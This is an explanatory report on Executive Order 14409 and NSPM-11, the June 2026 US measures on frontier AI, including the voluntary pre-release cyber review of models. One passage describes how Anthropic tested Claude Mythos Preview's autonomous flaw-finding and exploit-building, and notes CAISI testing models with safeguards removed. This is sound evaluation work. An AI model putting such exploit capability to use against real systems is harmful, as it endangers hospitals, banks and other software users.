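# Executive Order 14409 and NSPM-11: the Trump administration's June 2026 measures on frontier AI

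## What are the two documents, and which agencies do they put in charge?

Executive Order 14409 and National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) are two directives on artificial intelligence that President Donald Trump signed three days apart in June 2026. Both concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, built by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The order sets up a voluntary pre-release government review of the models with the strongest cyber capabilities (skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software). The memorandum directs the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and sets terms for the companies that supply it. Neither document is an act of Congress or places a direct legal duty on a company.

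Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it on 5 June as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order assigns tasks to named officials section by section, with no list of addressees, and most tasks are due within 30 or 60 days (2 July and 1 August). One group of tasks concerns the defence of government networks, and includes a clearinghouse to coordinate the use of AI to find and patch software flaws. Another concerns the review, in which developers who take part give the government access to a model up to 30 days before other chosen organisations receive it. The Attorney General must also prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The White House stressed in its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that the order authorises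 no mandatory licensing of AI models.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) followed on 5 June, under the subject line "Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise". Trump addressed it to fifteen officials: the secretaries of State, the Treasury, War, Energy and Homeland Security; the Attorney General; the directors of national intelligence, the CIA, the FBI, the budget office and the personnel office; the National Cyber Director; and three White House assistants. The list omits the Secretary of Commerce, whose department houses the government's civilian centre for testing AI models. The memorandum covers the buying, testing, securing and staffing of AI for national security work, mostly with deadlines of 90 or 120 days. It replaces National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden administration's directive on the same subject.

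The memorandum is dated 5 June 2026, both in the White House text and in the Office of the Federal Register's catalogue entry, *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). Some accounts date it 6 June, as Klare (2026) does throughout *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, an article for Arms Control Today. The memorandum's deadlines run from its date, so the 90-day tasks fell due on 3 September and the 120-day tasks on 3 October.

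### What kind of instruments they are

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the officials who run the executive branch. Neither the Constitution nor any statute defines the term. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), written for Congress's research staff, explains that courts and Congress nonetheless accept that presidents may issue such orders, and that an order has the force of law if it rests on a power the president holds. That power must come from either Article II of the Constitution, which vests executive power in the president, or Congress.

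A national security presidential memorandum has the same legal effect as an executive order. Presidents since the Second World War have used a separate series of directives for defence and intelligence matters, and each administration tends to rename the series. George W. Bush's were National Security Presidential Directives and Barack Obama's were Presidential Policy Directives, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019). The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on law, concluded in *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000) that a directive's legal effect depends on the substance of the president's decision, whatever the form of the document. It cited a 1945 opinion that treated a letter from President Roosevelt as a directive with the force of law.

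The form does affect whether the public can read a document. A statute requires the government to print executive orders in the Federal Register, except those that bind only federal agencies and their staff or otherwise lack general legal effect. But many national security directives stay secret for years or decades. The White House published the main text of this memorandum, but section 3 calls for a classified annex.

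Both June documents bind agencies and their heads, and affect companies indirectly. In each, Trump invokes only "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" in general, and names no statute that would let the government compel a private developer to hand over a model. A developer becomes subject to the order's review by agreeing to take part, and to the memorandum's terms by selling to a national security agency. The indirect effects can still be large, because changing what agencies buy, and from whom, affects everyone who sells to them.

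Each document ends with the same standard clauses, copied so closely that the memorandum's own closing section refers to itself as "this order". Three of them matter for what follows:

- Nothing in the document impairs authority that a statute gives to an agency or its head. If Congress has assigned a decision to a particular official, the president's text does not move it elsewhere.
- Agencies must carry out the document "consistent with applicable law and subject to the availability of appropriations". Neither text brings new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing on the order for members of Congress, points out that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.
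- The document creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer that thought an agency had mishandled its model could not sue on the strength of the order's promise of confidentiality. It would have to find a breach of a contract or a statute.

Courts can still review the agencies' actions despite the last clause. Richards notes that challengers usually cannot sue over a president's directive itself under the Administrative Procedure Act, but they can challenge what an agency does to carry it out, and a court will set that action aside if it conflicts with a statute or the Constitution. The memorandum works through contracts, and in 1996 a federal appeals court struck down an executive order that used a similar method. That order barred the government from contracting with employers who permanently replaced lawful strikers.

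Both documents stay in force after the president who signed them leaves office, unless they are revoked. A later president can revoke either one with a signature, for any reason. In 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered most federal contractors to post notices telling workers that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in 1993, George W. Bush reinstated the requirement in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009. Trump rescinded Joe Biden's main order on AI, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Congress could make either of the June measures more durable by writing it into statute. It could also refuse to fund them, or override by statute any part that rests on powers Congress delegated.

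### Terms that decide who is covered

Both documents use the term "frontier model", but neither defines it. The memorandum's definitions section covers "steerability" and "chain of command" but not "frontier model". The term ordinarily means the most capable general-purpose models at the time, so the models it refers to change every few months. The order bases its review on a narrower category, the *covered frontier model*, which is a model that the Director of the National Security Agency has found to pass a threshold of cyber capability. The government measures this capability with secret tests. A model could be at the frontier in every other respect and still not be covered.

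"National security system", by contrast, has an exact statutory meaning, reproduced in NIST's glossary entry *national security system*. It is an information system, run by an agency or by a contractor on its behalf, that meets at least one of two tests. The first is that the system involves intelligence activities, cryptologic work related to national security, the command of military forces or equipment integral to a weapon, or is "critical to the direct fulfillment of military or intelligence missions". The second is that the system is protected at all times because it holds classified information. Routine payroll, finance, logistics and personnel systems do not qualify as mission-critical, though one that held classified data would still meet the second test. The classification matters because these systems have different rules and overseers from the rest of the civilian government.

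The memorandum covers more than such systems. Its "national security enterprise" includes the Department of War, the intelligence agencies, and any other agency that develops, deploys or uses a national security system "or otherwise serve[s] a national security role", a phrase with no obvious limit.

The most important term in the order's defensive provisions is "critical infrastructure." A 2001 statute defines it as systems and assets so vital that their loss would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. Federal agencies divide it into 16 sectors, and private companies own much of it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The definition has been hard to apply. By 2006 a national database of such assets had 77,069 entries, including petting zoos, while a later list of priority assets had 1,404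 in May 2021. The order doesn't define the term, but its examples are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Few of these would be vital to the nation individually, so Trump seems to be using the term broadly.

### The agencies

Section 3 of the order puts three departments jointly in charge of the review: the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency), and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through its cyber agency). Other bodies need only be consulted. The memorandum gives most of its work to the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence, and White House officials check much of it.

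The **National Security Agency** (NSA) has the most power across the two documents. It is part of the Department of Defense, which both documents call the Department of War, a secondary title Trump gave it in September 2025. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems. Its director is also the "National Manager" for national security systems, who can approve their cryptography and issue emergency directives when a serious threat appears. The director decides what counts as a covered frontier model under the order. The agency also helps companies guard their models against theft and helps write the methods for testing AI in national security work under the memorandum.

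The **Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency** (CISA) is its civilian counterpart. Congress created it in 2018 within the Department of Homeland Security. It coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure, mostly through voluntary partnerships with the owners, and can issue binding instructions on cyber defence to civilian federal agencies. CISA was already weakened when the order was issued, because in March 2025 Homeland Security had ended the arrangements under which companies and officials discussed infrastructure risks in confidence.

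The order puts the **Treasury** in charge of the clearinghouse, with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director consulting. The Treasury is less obviously a cyber agency. It manages public finances and sanctions, and is the government's main contact with banks on the security of their systems.

The **Department of Commerce** has the smallest role, although it had the most experience testing models in cooperation with their developers. Its **National Institute of Standards and Technology** (NIST) writes technical standards, including the baseline security standards that much of the government follows. NIST's **Center for AI Standards and Innovation** (CAISI) evaluates AI models. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. The memorandum gives Commerce no tasks, and the order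 requires the three lead departments to consult Commerce through NIST's director but does not mention CAISI.

Several White House officials appear in both texts. Under the order, the NSA's director must consult two of them before deciding which models the review covers. One is the **National Cyber Director**, who advises the president on cyber policy and coordinates it across agencies. The other is the **Assistant to the President for Science and Technology**, the president's chief adviser on those subjects, who has a larger role under the memorandum that includes planning the computing power national security agencies will need. The **Director of National Intelligence**, who oversees the CIA, the NSA and the other intelligence agencies, has no role in the order but shares many of the memorandum's main tasks with the Secretary of War.

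The **Committee on National Security Systems** sets security rules that bind every agency with a national security system. The order gave it 30 days to prioritise the cyber defence of those systems, and the memorandum gave it and the White House budget office 90 days to issue a policy on how AI may be used in them. Before either deadline, Trump reorganised the committee through a further directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12*. He signed it on 12 June, according to HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* (2026). The directive re-established the committee under a chair from the National Security Council staff, with four members: the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence, the budget director and the NSA's director, each acting through a deputy or technology chief. Commerce, CISA,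 the National Cyber Director and the science assistant may only recommend advisers. The directive also gave the committee 30 days to rewrite its operating procedures, a period that included the order's 2 July deadline.

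## Why did the White House turn to reviewing models before release?

Trump spent 2025 removing federal constraints on AI developers, but his June 2026 order invited them to show the government their most cyber-capable models before release. The main cause was a jump in AI models' ability to break into software, which Anthropic made public in April 2026. Trump's advisers and allies disagreed about whether this jump justified a review, and he turned down one version of the order on the day he was due to sign it.

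### The 2025 policy

In his executive order on AI, Biden had asked developers to evaluate the safety of their models and to report on those with possible military uses. Three days after rescinding that order, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He directed three White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to produce an action plan within 180 days. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. Weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would be won "by building" and not "by hand-wringing about safety".

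The AI Action Plan came out on 23 July 2025. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary from a Georgetown University research centre, attributes the plan to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser. CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), an annotated edition from a Washington think tank, reproduces much of the text. The three men argued that the United States was in a race for AI dominance, that private companies would win it, and that regulation would slow them down. They wrote that AI was "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", and quoted Vance's point that onerous rules would "unfairly benefit incumbents", presumably because large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

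This reasoning counts against any rule that makes a developer wait for official approval, but not against government testing as such, and the plan recommended some. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, was to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks, in partnership with their developers. According to the plan, American models were ahead, so their risks were a preview of what foreign adversaries would soon have. The administration therefore already favoured voluntary testing in 2025, and the argument in 2026 was largely about whether a more formal scheme would stay voluntary.

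Trump continued to push for deregulation through the end of the year. In December he signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which was meant to limit state laws on AI. In it he described Biden's policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

### Claude Mythos and the cyber alarm

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The model was too good at finding software flaws and turning them into exploits, or working attacks.

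*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described how Anthropic tested the model. The company placed a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet, gave the model a short prompt asking it to find a security flaw, and let it work on its own. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to check. It then either reported that there was no bug or produced a report with a demonstration of the attack. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, starting with those most likely to contain bugs, and a final copy screened the reports for importance.

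The oldest flaw it found this way was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The bug would have let an attacker crash a machine remotely just by connecting to it. The thousand runs that found the bug cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the problem.

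Earlier models could also find flaws, but they were much worse at exploiting them, and this was the new model's biggest advantage. Carlini and colleagues gave two models the same set of flaws in the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced one 181 times. In a second test, the models tried to crash about a thousand open-source projects through roughly 7,000 entry points. The researchers graded each crash from 1 to 5, where 5 meant complete control over what the program did. Opus 4.6 reached grade 3 once and went no higher, while Mythos Preview reached grade 5 on ten fully patched targets. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an attack in the evening and had a working one by morning.

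The model found a serious flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart, but could not build a working exploit for it. Still, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) confirmed in May that its ability to build complete attacks was one of the main reasons for withholding the model.

This was also a matter for governments because other companies' models were likely to acquire the same ability to attack software, and because repairs were slow. Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for such attacks; the skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning. The model had found thousands of severe flaws, but when Anthropic announced it, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of those it had found. Carlini and colleagues expected defenders to benefit most in the long run, as they had from earlier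 security tools, but thought attackers might have the advantage in the short term if developers released such models carelessly.

Anthropic responded by giving defenders a head start. Under Project Glasswing, it gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits. The order's plan to give "trusted partners" early access is similar, except that the government gets the model first and helps choose who gets it next.

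Anthropic was also discussing the model with US officials, although it was in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract. Soon after the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model, according to *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026). Bessent's early involvement may help explain why the order gave the Treasury such a large role.

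Anthropic's lead was brief. By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's capabilities, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, and Chinese companies were trying to catch up. By October, Anthropic was offering a successor, Claude Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who qualified for access.

### What CAISI was already doing

The government could already test unreleased models without an executive order. CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, under Biden. In August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the institute's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on early access to their models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed and restructured the institute in June 2025 but kept it as the industry's main point of contact for testing, according to the House Science Committee (2026). (It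 has since been renamed again, as the title of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows.) CAISI also renegotiated the two agreements to fit the new administration's priorities.

On 5 May 2026, while the White House was working on its own plans, CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the developers with which it had testing agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the most detail on the testing. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so evaluators could see what the models could do when they did not refuse. Experts from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

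Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), a law firm's analysis, overstates the change when it describes the order as inserting the government into the pipeline before public release "for the first time". CAISI already had a role at that stage. The order added a formal category, the covered frontier model, with a secret threshold and an official to apply it. It also gave the government a defined period of access and a say in which organisations receive the model next. Finally, it moved the lead from Commerce, where CAISI has a mandate for *unclassified* evaluations, to the Treasury and the security agencies. This last change may matter most to developers, who had spent almost two years building a working relationship with a civilian testing body.

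### From the first briefings to the cancelled signing

In the last week of April, White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for an order broader than the one Trump eventually signed. Axios, citing the New York Times, reported that the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting all new AI models before release, with a working group of executives and officials to design the process. Some officials wanted the government to have first access to models without the power to block them. Others went further in public and compared the scheme to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve new drugs before companies can sell them. A White House official told Axios that talk of an order was "speculation".

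Officials from several agencies then negotiated the wording for weeks. By Tuesday 19 May they had a draft, and the Office of the National Cyber Director held a briefing on it. OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller developer Reflection AI were invited, along with cloud providers, chipmakers, cybersecurity firms and banks, according to The Information. Under the draft, participation would be voluntary, and the government would have access to a model for up to 90 days.

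Trump was due to sign the order in the Oval Office on 21 May, in front of technology executives. He called off the signing a few hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already on their way to Washington. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters. He said that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead".

Reports differ on who persuaded Trump. The evidence is strongest for Sacks, who had left his White House post in late March. According to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, officials had thought he supported the order, but he began raising objections the night before the ceremony and called Trump on Thursday morning, surprising White House staff. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, and Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, also made last-minute calls. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark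 Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* also attributed the decision to all three men.

Musk called the Post's account false. "I still don't know what was in that executive order," he wrote on X, adding that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. According to The Jakarta Post's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (2026), Meta also disputed the account, saying Zuckerberg had talked to Trump only afterwards. These accounts may be compatible. If Trump cancelled the ceremony in the morning and decided what to do about the draft later that day, both men could have spoken to him between the two decisions. But the reports rest largely on unnamed people and don't settle the matter.

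The White House had invited Zuckerberg, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI to the ceremony, but none of them could come. Politico reported that this also played a part in Trump's decision to delay the order, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026).

OpenAI supported the order, according to Semafor's source, and Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also indicated support. After the signing, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions". People at leading developers told Axios that they were cooperating partly to avoid "more draconian steps".

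### The argument inside the White House

The push for a review came from the West Wing and the National Security Council, and the National Cyber Director's office presented the draft to industry. Their case started with how slowly flaws are fixed. In April and May only a few companies had models of this kind, and they restricted who could use them. Other developers would soon have them and might be less careful. Until then, each week that defenders had such a model and attackers did not gave defenders time to find and fix flaws. The government also had its own networks to protect, and could prepare better if it saw a new model early. Supporters could say that because cooperation would be voluntary, a company that found the terms too burdensome could decline.

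According to Semafor, the opponents had allies at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Sacks reportedly told Trump and his aides that the review would slow American companies in their race with China, and that a voluntary process could become mandatory. The Axios article *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quoted a source who called the order "unnecessary" and "just something doomers wanted", using a dismissive term for people who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe. Some later accounts attributed those remarks to Sacks, but Axios attributed them only to someone familiar with the events, who also said that Trump "just hates regulation".

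The charge that the order was unnecessary has some merit, because Anthropic had held its model back, organised a group of defenders and talked to the government without an order. But that depended on one company's judgement, and nothing guaranteed that the next developer would do the same.

The argument about delay is harder to dismiss, at least against the May draft. GPT-5.5 caught up with Mythos Preview in about a month, so a company that waited the full 90 days could have lost its whole lead. A long window could also have worked against the order's purpose. The 90 days came before the model's release to *other trusted partners*, including operators of critical infrastructure, so banks and hospitals might have waited three months for a tool meant to protect them. Supporters could reply that 90 days was a maximum, and that GPT-5.5 showed how quickly dangerous capabilities spread.

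### What changed before 2 June

Trump signed the order twelve days later, without a ceremony. The opening and most of the remaining text were unchanged. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, compared the two versions and found two notable differences, both in the section on the review.

The first change shortened the review window from up to 90 days to up to 30. Some people in the industry had wanted 14. (A few reports said the draft required "at least" 90 days, but *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) quotes the wording as "up to 90 days".) The second change added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult. The draft had the agencies consult the director of NIST, who works under the secretary; the signed order has them consult the secretary "through" the director. This gives Secretary Lutnick a formal place in the discussions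 but does not restore Commerce's lead.

The shorter window addressed much of the complaint about delay but did little about Sacks's other worry. The signed order ruled out mandatory licensing, but the May draft had too, so the clause was not a concession to him, and a later order could undo it. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vance, thought that Sacks had perhaps won the battle over timing but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway".

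The White House had made the larger retreat earlier, between the first reports and the May draft, when it replaced a plan to vet all new models with a voluntary review of those with the strongest cyber capabilities. On the day of the signing, it wrote on social media, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models," and said that doing so would chill free speech and innovation.

Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the order but said that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". His criticism is fair about Biden's order, which Trump had revoked without a comparable replacement, but less fair about CAISI, which had kept testing models throughout. The June limits on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which came within weeks, were the first test of Sacks's fear that a voluntary process would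 become compulsory.

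## How does a model go through review under Executive Order 14409?

Section 3 of the order sets out the review, and every step is optional for the developer. A developer first asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The two then choose trusted partners together, and the developer releases the model to them. The developer can then release the model publicly whenever it likes. The agencies had until 1 August 2026 to build the tests and design the "voluntary framework" that would turn these clauses into a working procedure.

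### The benchmark and the threshold

Section 3(a) of the order, as published in the Federal Register, calls for "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The tasks are secret, but they could resemble Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview. If so, the threshold might be the top grade on Anthropic's crash scale against fully patched software. Mythos Preview reached that grade, but the company's next-best model did not.

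Unlike this capability test, earlier federal thresholds relied on computing power, as Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026) point out in *New AI Executive Order*, a law firm's briefing. Biden's 2023 order, for example, based its reporting rule on the amount of computation used to train a model. Developers can calculate that amount in advance, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A capability test measures the skill that worries the government, but developers can't be sure of the result until they have a model to test.

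The agencies must "maintain" the benchmark as well as develop it. The law firm Cooley, in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*, takes this to mean that the benchmark will presumably change as the frontier moves. The order leaves the agencies to decide whether the threshold rises with the frontier. If it stayed at the April 2026 level, most new models from the leading developers would soon exceed it, and the review would cover far more models than it did at first. If it rose, a model as capable as Mythos Preview would eventually drop out of the review, although it would be no less dangerous to a hospital with unpatched software.

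### Who makes the determination

The Director of the NSA makes the determination but must first consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, "as appropriate", other representatives of the Department of War. None of them has a veto. The NSA director does not have to consult Commerce or the Treasury, although the Treasury is one of the three departments in charge of designing the review.

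The order is slightly unclear about what the director determines. Read literally, "such a determination" refers to the threshold, because the sentence before it tells the agencies to "determine the threshold". Only section 3(b) addresses whether a particular model has passed the threshold, and there developers take the question to "the Federal Government" in general. Most readers assume that the director decides both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to that combination because one official would set the standard and apply it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes.

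The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the order chose an intelligence agency over a civilian one such as NIST. Federal standards usually go through public comment, but these will not, so developers may be unable to tell beforehand whether a model will count. Foreign developers' own governments may also object if they submit a model to an American spy agency. Still, there is a plausible case for the secrecy, since a published test would show attackers which skills the government fears most and let developers tune their models to score just below the threshold.

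Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) quotes a post in which Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, complained, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." He is right about the text, since Section 3(a) doesn't require a developer's consent to an assessment. The agencies need to share the results with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might never learn its score.

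But the NSA can't easily test an unreleased model unless the developer hands it over, so Koopman's point applies mainly to models already on sale. The label also has few direct effects. Section 3 imposes no duty on the developer of a covered model, and the label would affect a company that refused to take part mostly through the reactions of customers or officials who heard about it.

### Asking whether a model is covered

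Under section 3(b)(i), developers can approach the government about "model(s) under development", so they need not wait until a model is finished. The order names no office to approach and sets no deadline for an answer. The White House fact sheet describes a benchmark "against which industry may assess their models", which sounds like a test that companies run themselves, but section 3 does not provide for this. To run a classified test, a company would need staff with security clearances. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues advise developers to start preparing for this.

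The framework was meant to supply the missing detail. The agencies finished it by the deadline, but the White House did not publish it. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". This is vaguer than the order, which bases coverage on a cyber threshold.

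A month later, people in the industry still didn't know how to engage the government, who would review their models or how to tell whether a model was covered, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). One of them described the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". Large developers with staff in Washington can probably work with that definition, but smaller ones that the White House did not invite to its briefings have much less information.

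### The access period and its conditions

Once a model counts as covered, section 3(b)(ii) allows the developer to give the government access to it, subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The cybersecurity terms are meant to stop outsiders from stealing the model, and the insider-risk terms to stop government staff from copying or leaking it. A thief who obtained a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would have both the company's main product and a powerful hacking tool. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models could attract attackers. It also expects participating companies to face more probing questions about their models' design and training data.

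The order lists these headings but leaves the terms to the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The few terms that have leaked concern security: only a limited number of government employees would have access to the models, the models would stay in high-security environments, and detailed logs would record who used them. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, rather than early versions.

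Section 3(b)(ii) gives no purpose for the access, so the "use" terms could prove the most contentious. If the terms allowed, agencies could use the model in their own work as well as test it, though most commentators assume that the government will spend the 30 days testing. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government system, or security testing.

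The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in late August that the agency wanted access to all the models and would "take advantage of that". The NSA was already using versions of Mythos experimentally, according to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One. It was testing the defences of US military networks and measuring how well the model found weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. A developer that objects to some military uses would want the terms to state whether such work may begin during the review.

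Another difficulty is that no clause sets terms for testing done before the access period. The access period applies only to *covered* frontier models, so the government must do at least some testing before the 30 days start, but the confidentiality and use conditions appear only in the clause on the access period. The agencies may run the two stages together. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, treats them as one in *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) and asks what happens if the benchmarking is unfinished when the 30 days run out.

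Under section 3(b)(iii), the developer and the government "collaborate" to select the trusted partners who receive the model early, mainly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The order sets no criteria for choosing them and gives neither side the final decision. If the government wants to include a bank and the developer refuses, the bank is presumably left out, because the developer holds the model and can leave the process.

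### A timeline with dates

Suppose a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners on 1 October and release it to the public on 1 November. The 30 days are counted back from 1 October, so government access may begin on 1 September.

| Date | What happens | Rule in section 3 |
|---|---|---|
| August or earlier | The developer asks whether the model is covered, and the government assesses it | 3(b)(i), with no deadline for an answer |
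| 1 September | Government access may begin | 3(b)(ii), up to 30 days before planned release to "other trusted partners" |
| 1 October | Trusted partners receive the model | 3(b)(iii), with partners chosen jointly |
| 1 November | The developer releases the model to the public | None |

Many summaries count back from public release instead. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs AI Cybersecurity Order After Debate Over Its Reach* (2026) describes access up to 30 days before release "to the public", and King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* does the same. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* uses "before deployment" in its opening summary but gives the correct wording further down. In the example, counting back from 1 November would start the government's access on 2 October, a day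 after the partners had received the model. The word "other" in "other trusted partners" also suggests the government is meant to be the first of them.

The choice between these readings would have determined whether the government could review Mythos Preview, the model that prompted the order. If the order had been in force and the 30 days were counted back from Anthropic's partner release on 7 April, the government's access could have begun on 8 March. Under the public-release reading, the 30 days would never have started, because Anthropic planned no general release.

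The example also shows how much delay the order could cause. David Sacks, who had opposed the 90-day draft, called the change to 30 days a "game changer" because developers could now comply without delaying their releases. That is plausible if the government's access overlaps with a developer's own final tests. But in the example, 61 days pass between 1 September and 1 November, and the second month comes from giving partners the model before the public. A developer that would otherwise have released the model to everyone on 1 October would be delayed by a month, although the order sets no minimum length for the partner stage and the developer could make it much shorter.

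The dates can also change, because the period depends on when developers "plan to release" a model. If a rival launched a similar product and the developer brought the partner release forward to 20 September, the government would have 19 days. The order doesn't prohibit this, and a one-week review would also fit within "up to 30 days". If a developer skipped the partner stage, the period would presumably be counted back from public release, and the common summaries would then be correct.

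### What section 3(c) rules out

Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting for the development, publication, release or distribution of AI models. An agency therefore could not cite section 3 as authority to make a developer wait for approval.

Section 3(c) only prevents officials from reading a mandatory system into section 3. Both Defense One and Cooper and colleagues overstate it by describing it as a prohibition on such a system. An agency can still use powers it has from another source, such as a statute. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models, and section 3(c) did not affect those restrictions.

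Trump also gave up little by including the clause. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully have set up a licensing system without a statute authorizing it, and the order cites none. Developers can still quote the clause to an official who treats the 30 days as compulsory.

### No power to block and no duty to fix

Section 3 gives the government no power to stop or postpone a release. Suppose that on 20 September, in the example above, testers find that the model can break into a system that hundreds of hospitals use. They can tell the developer and ask for changes. The developer might strengthen the model's safeguards or put off the release, but the order requires neither, and the release can go ahead on 1 October as planned. The Brennan Center also concluded that the government can't block a release when it disagrees with the developer about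 how serious a flaw is or how to repair it. It added that developers know defying the government could hurt them in other ways. Levi and colleagues find no penalty for staying out of the review, though they think a company that did so might be at a disadvantage when bidding for government contracts.

A high benchmark score makes a model "covered", which makes government access and early release to partners possible. It has no other consequence under section 3, and no score counts as failing. The order sets no standard for safeguards, so a model that refuses almost every harmful request and one that refuses none could have the same status if their underlying skills were equal.

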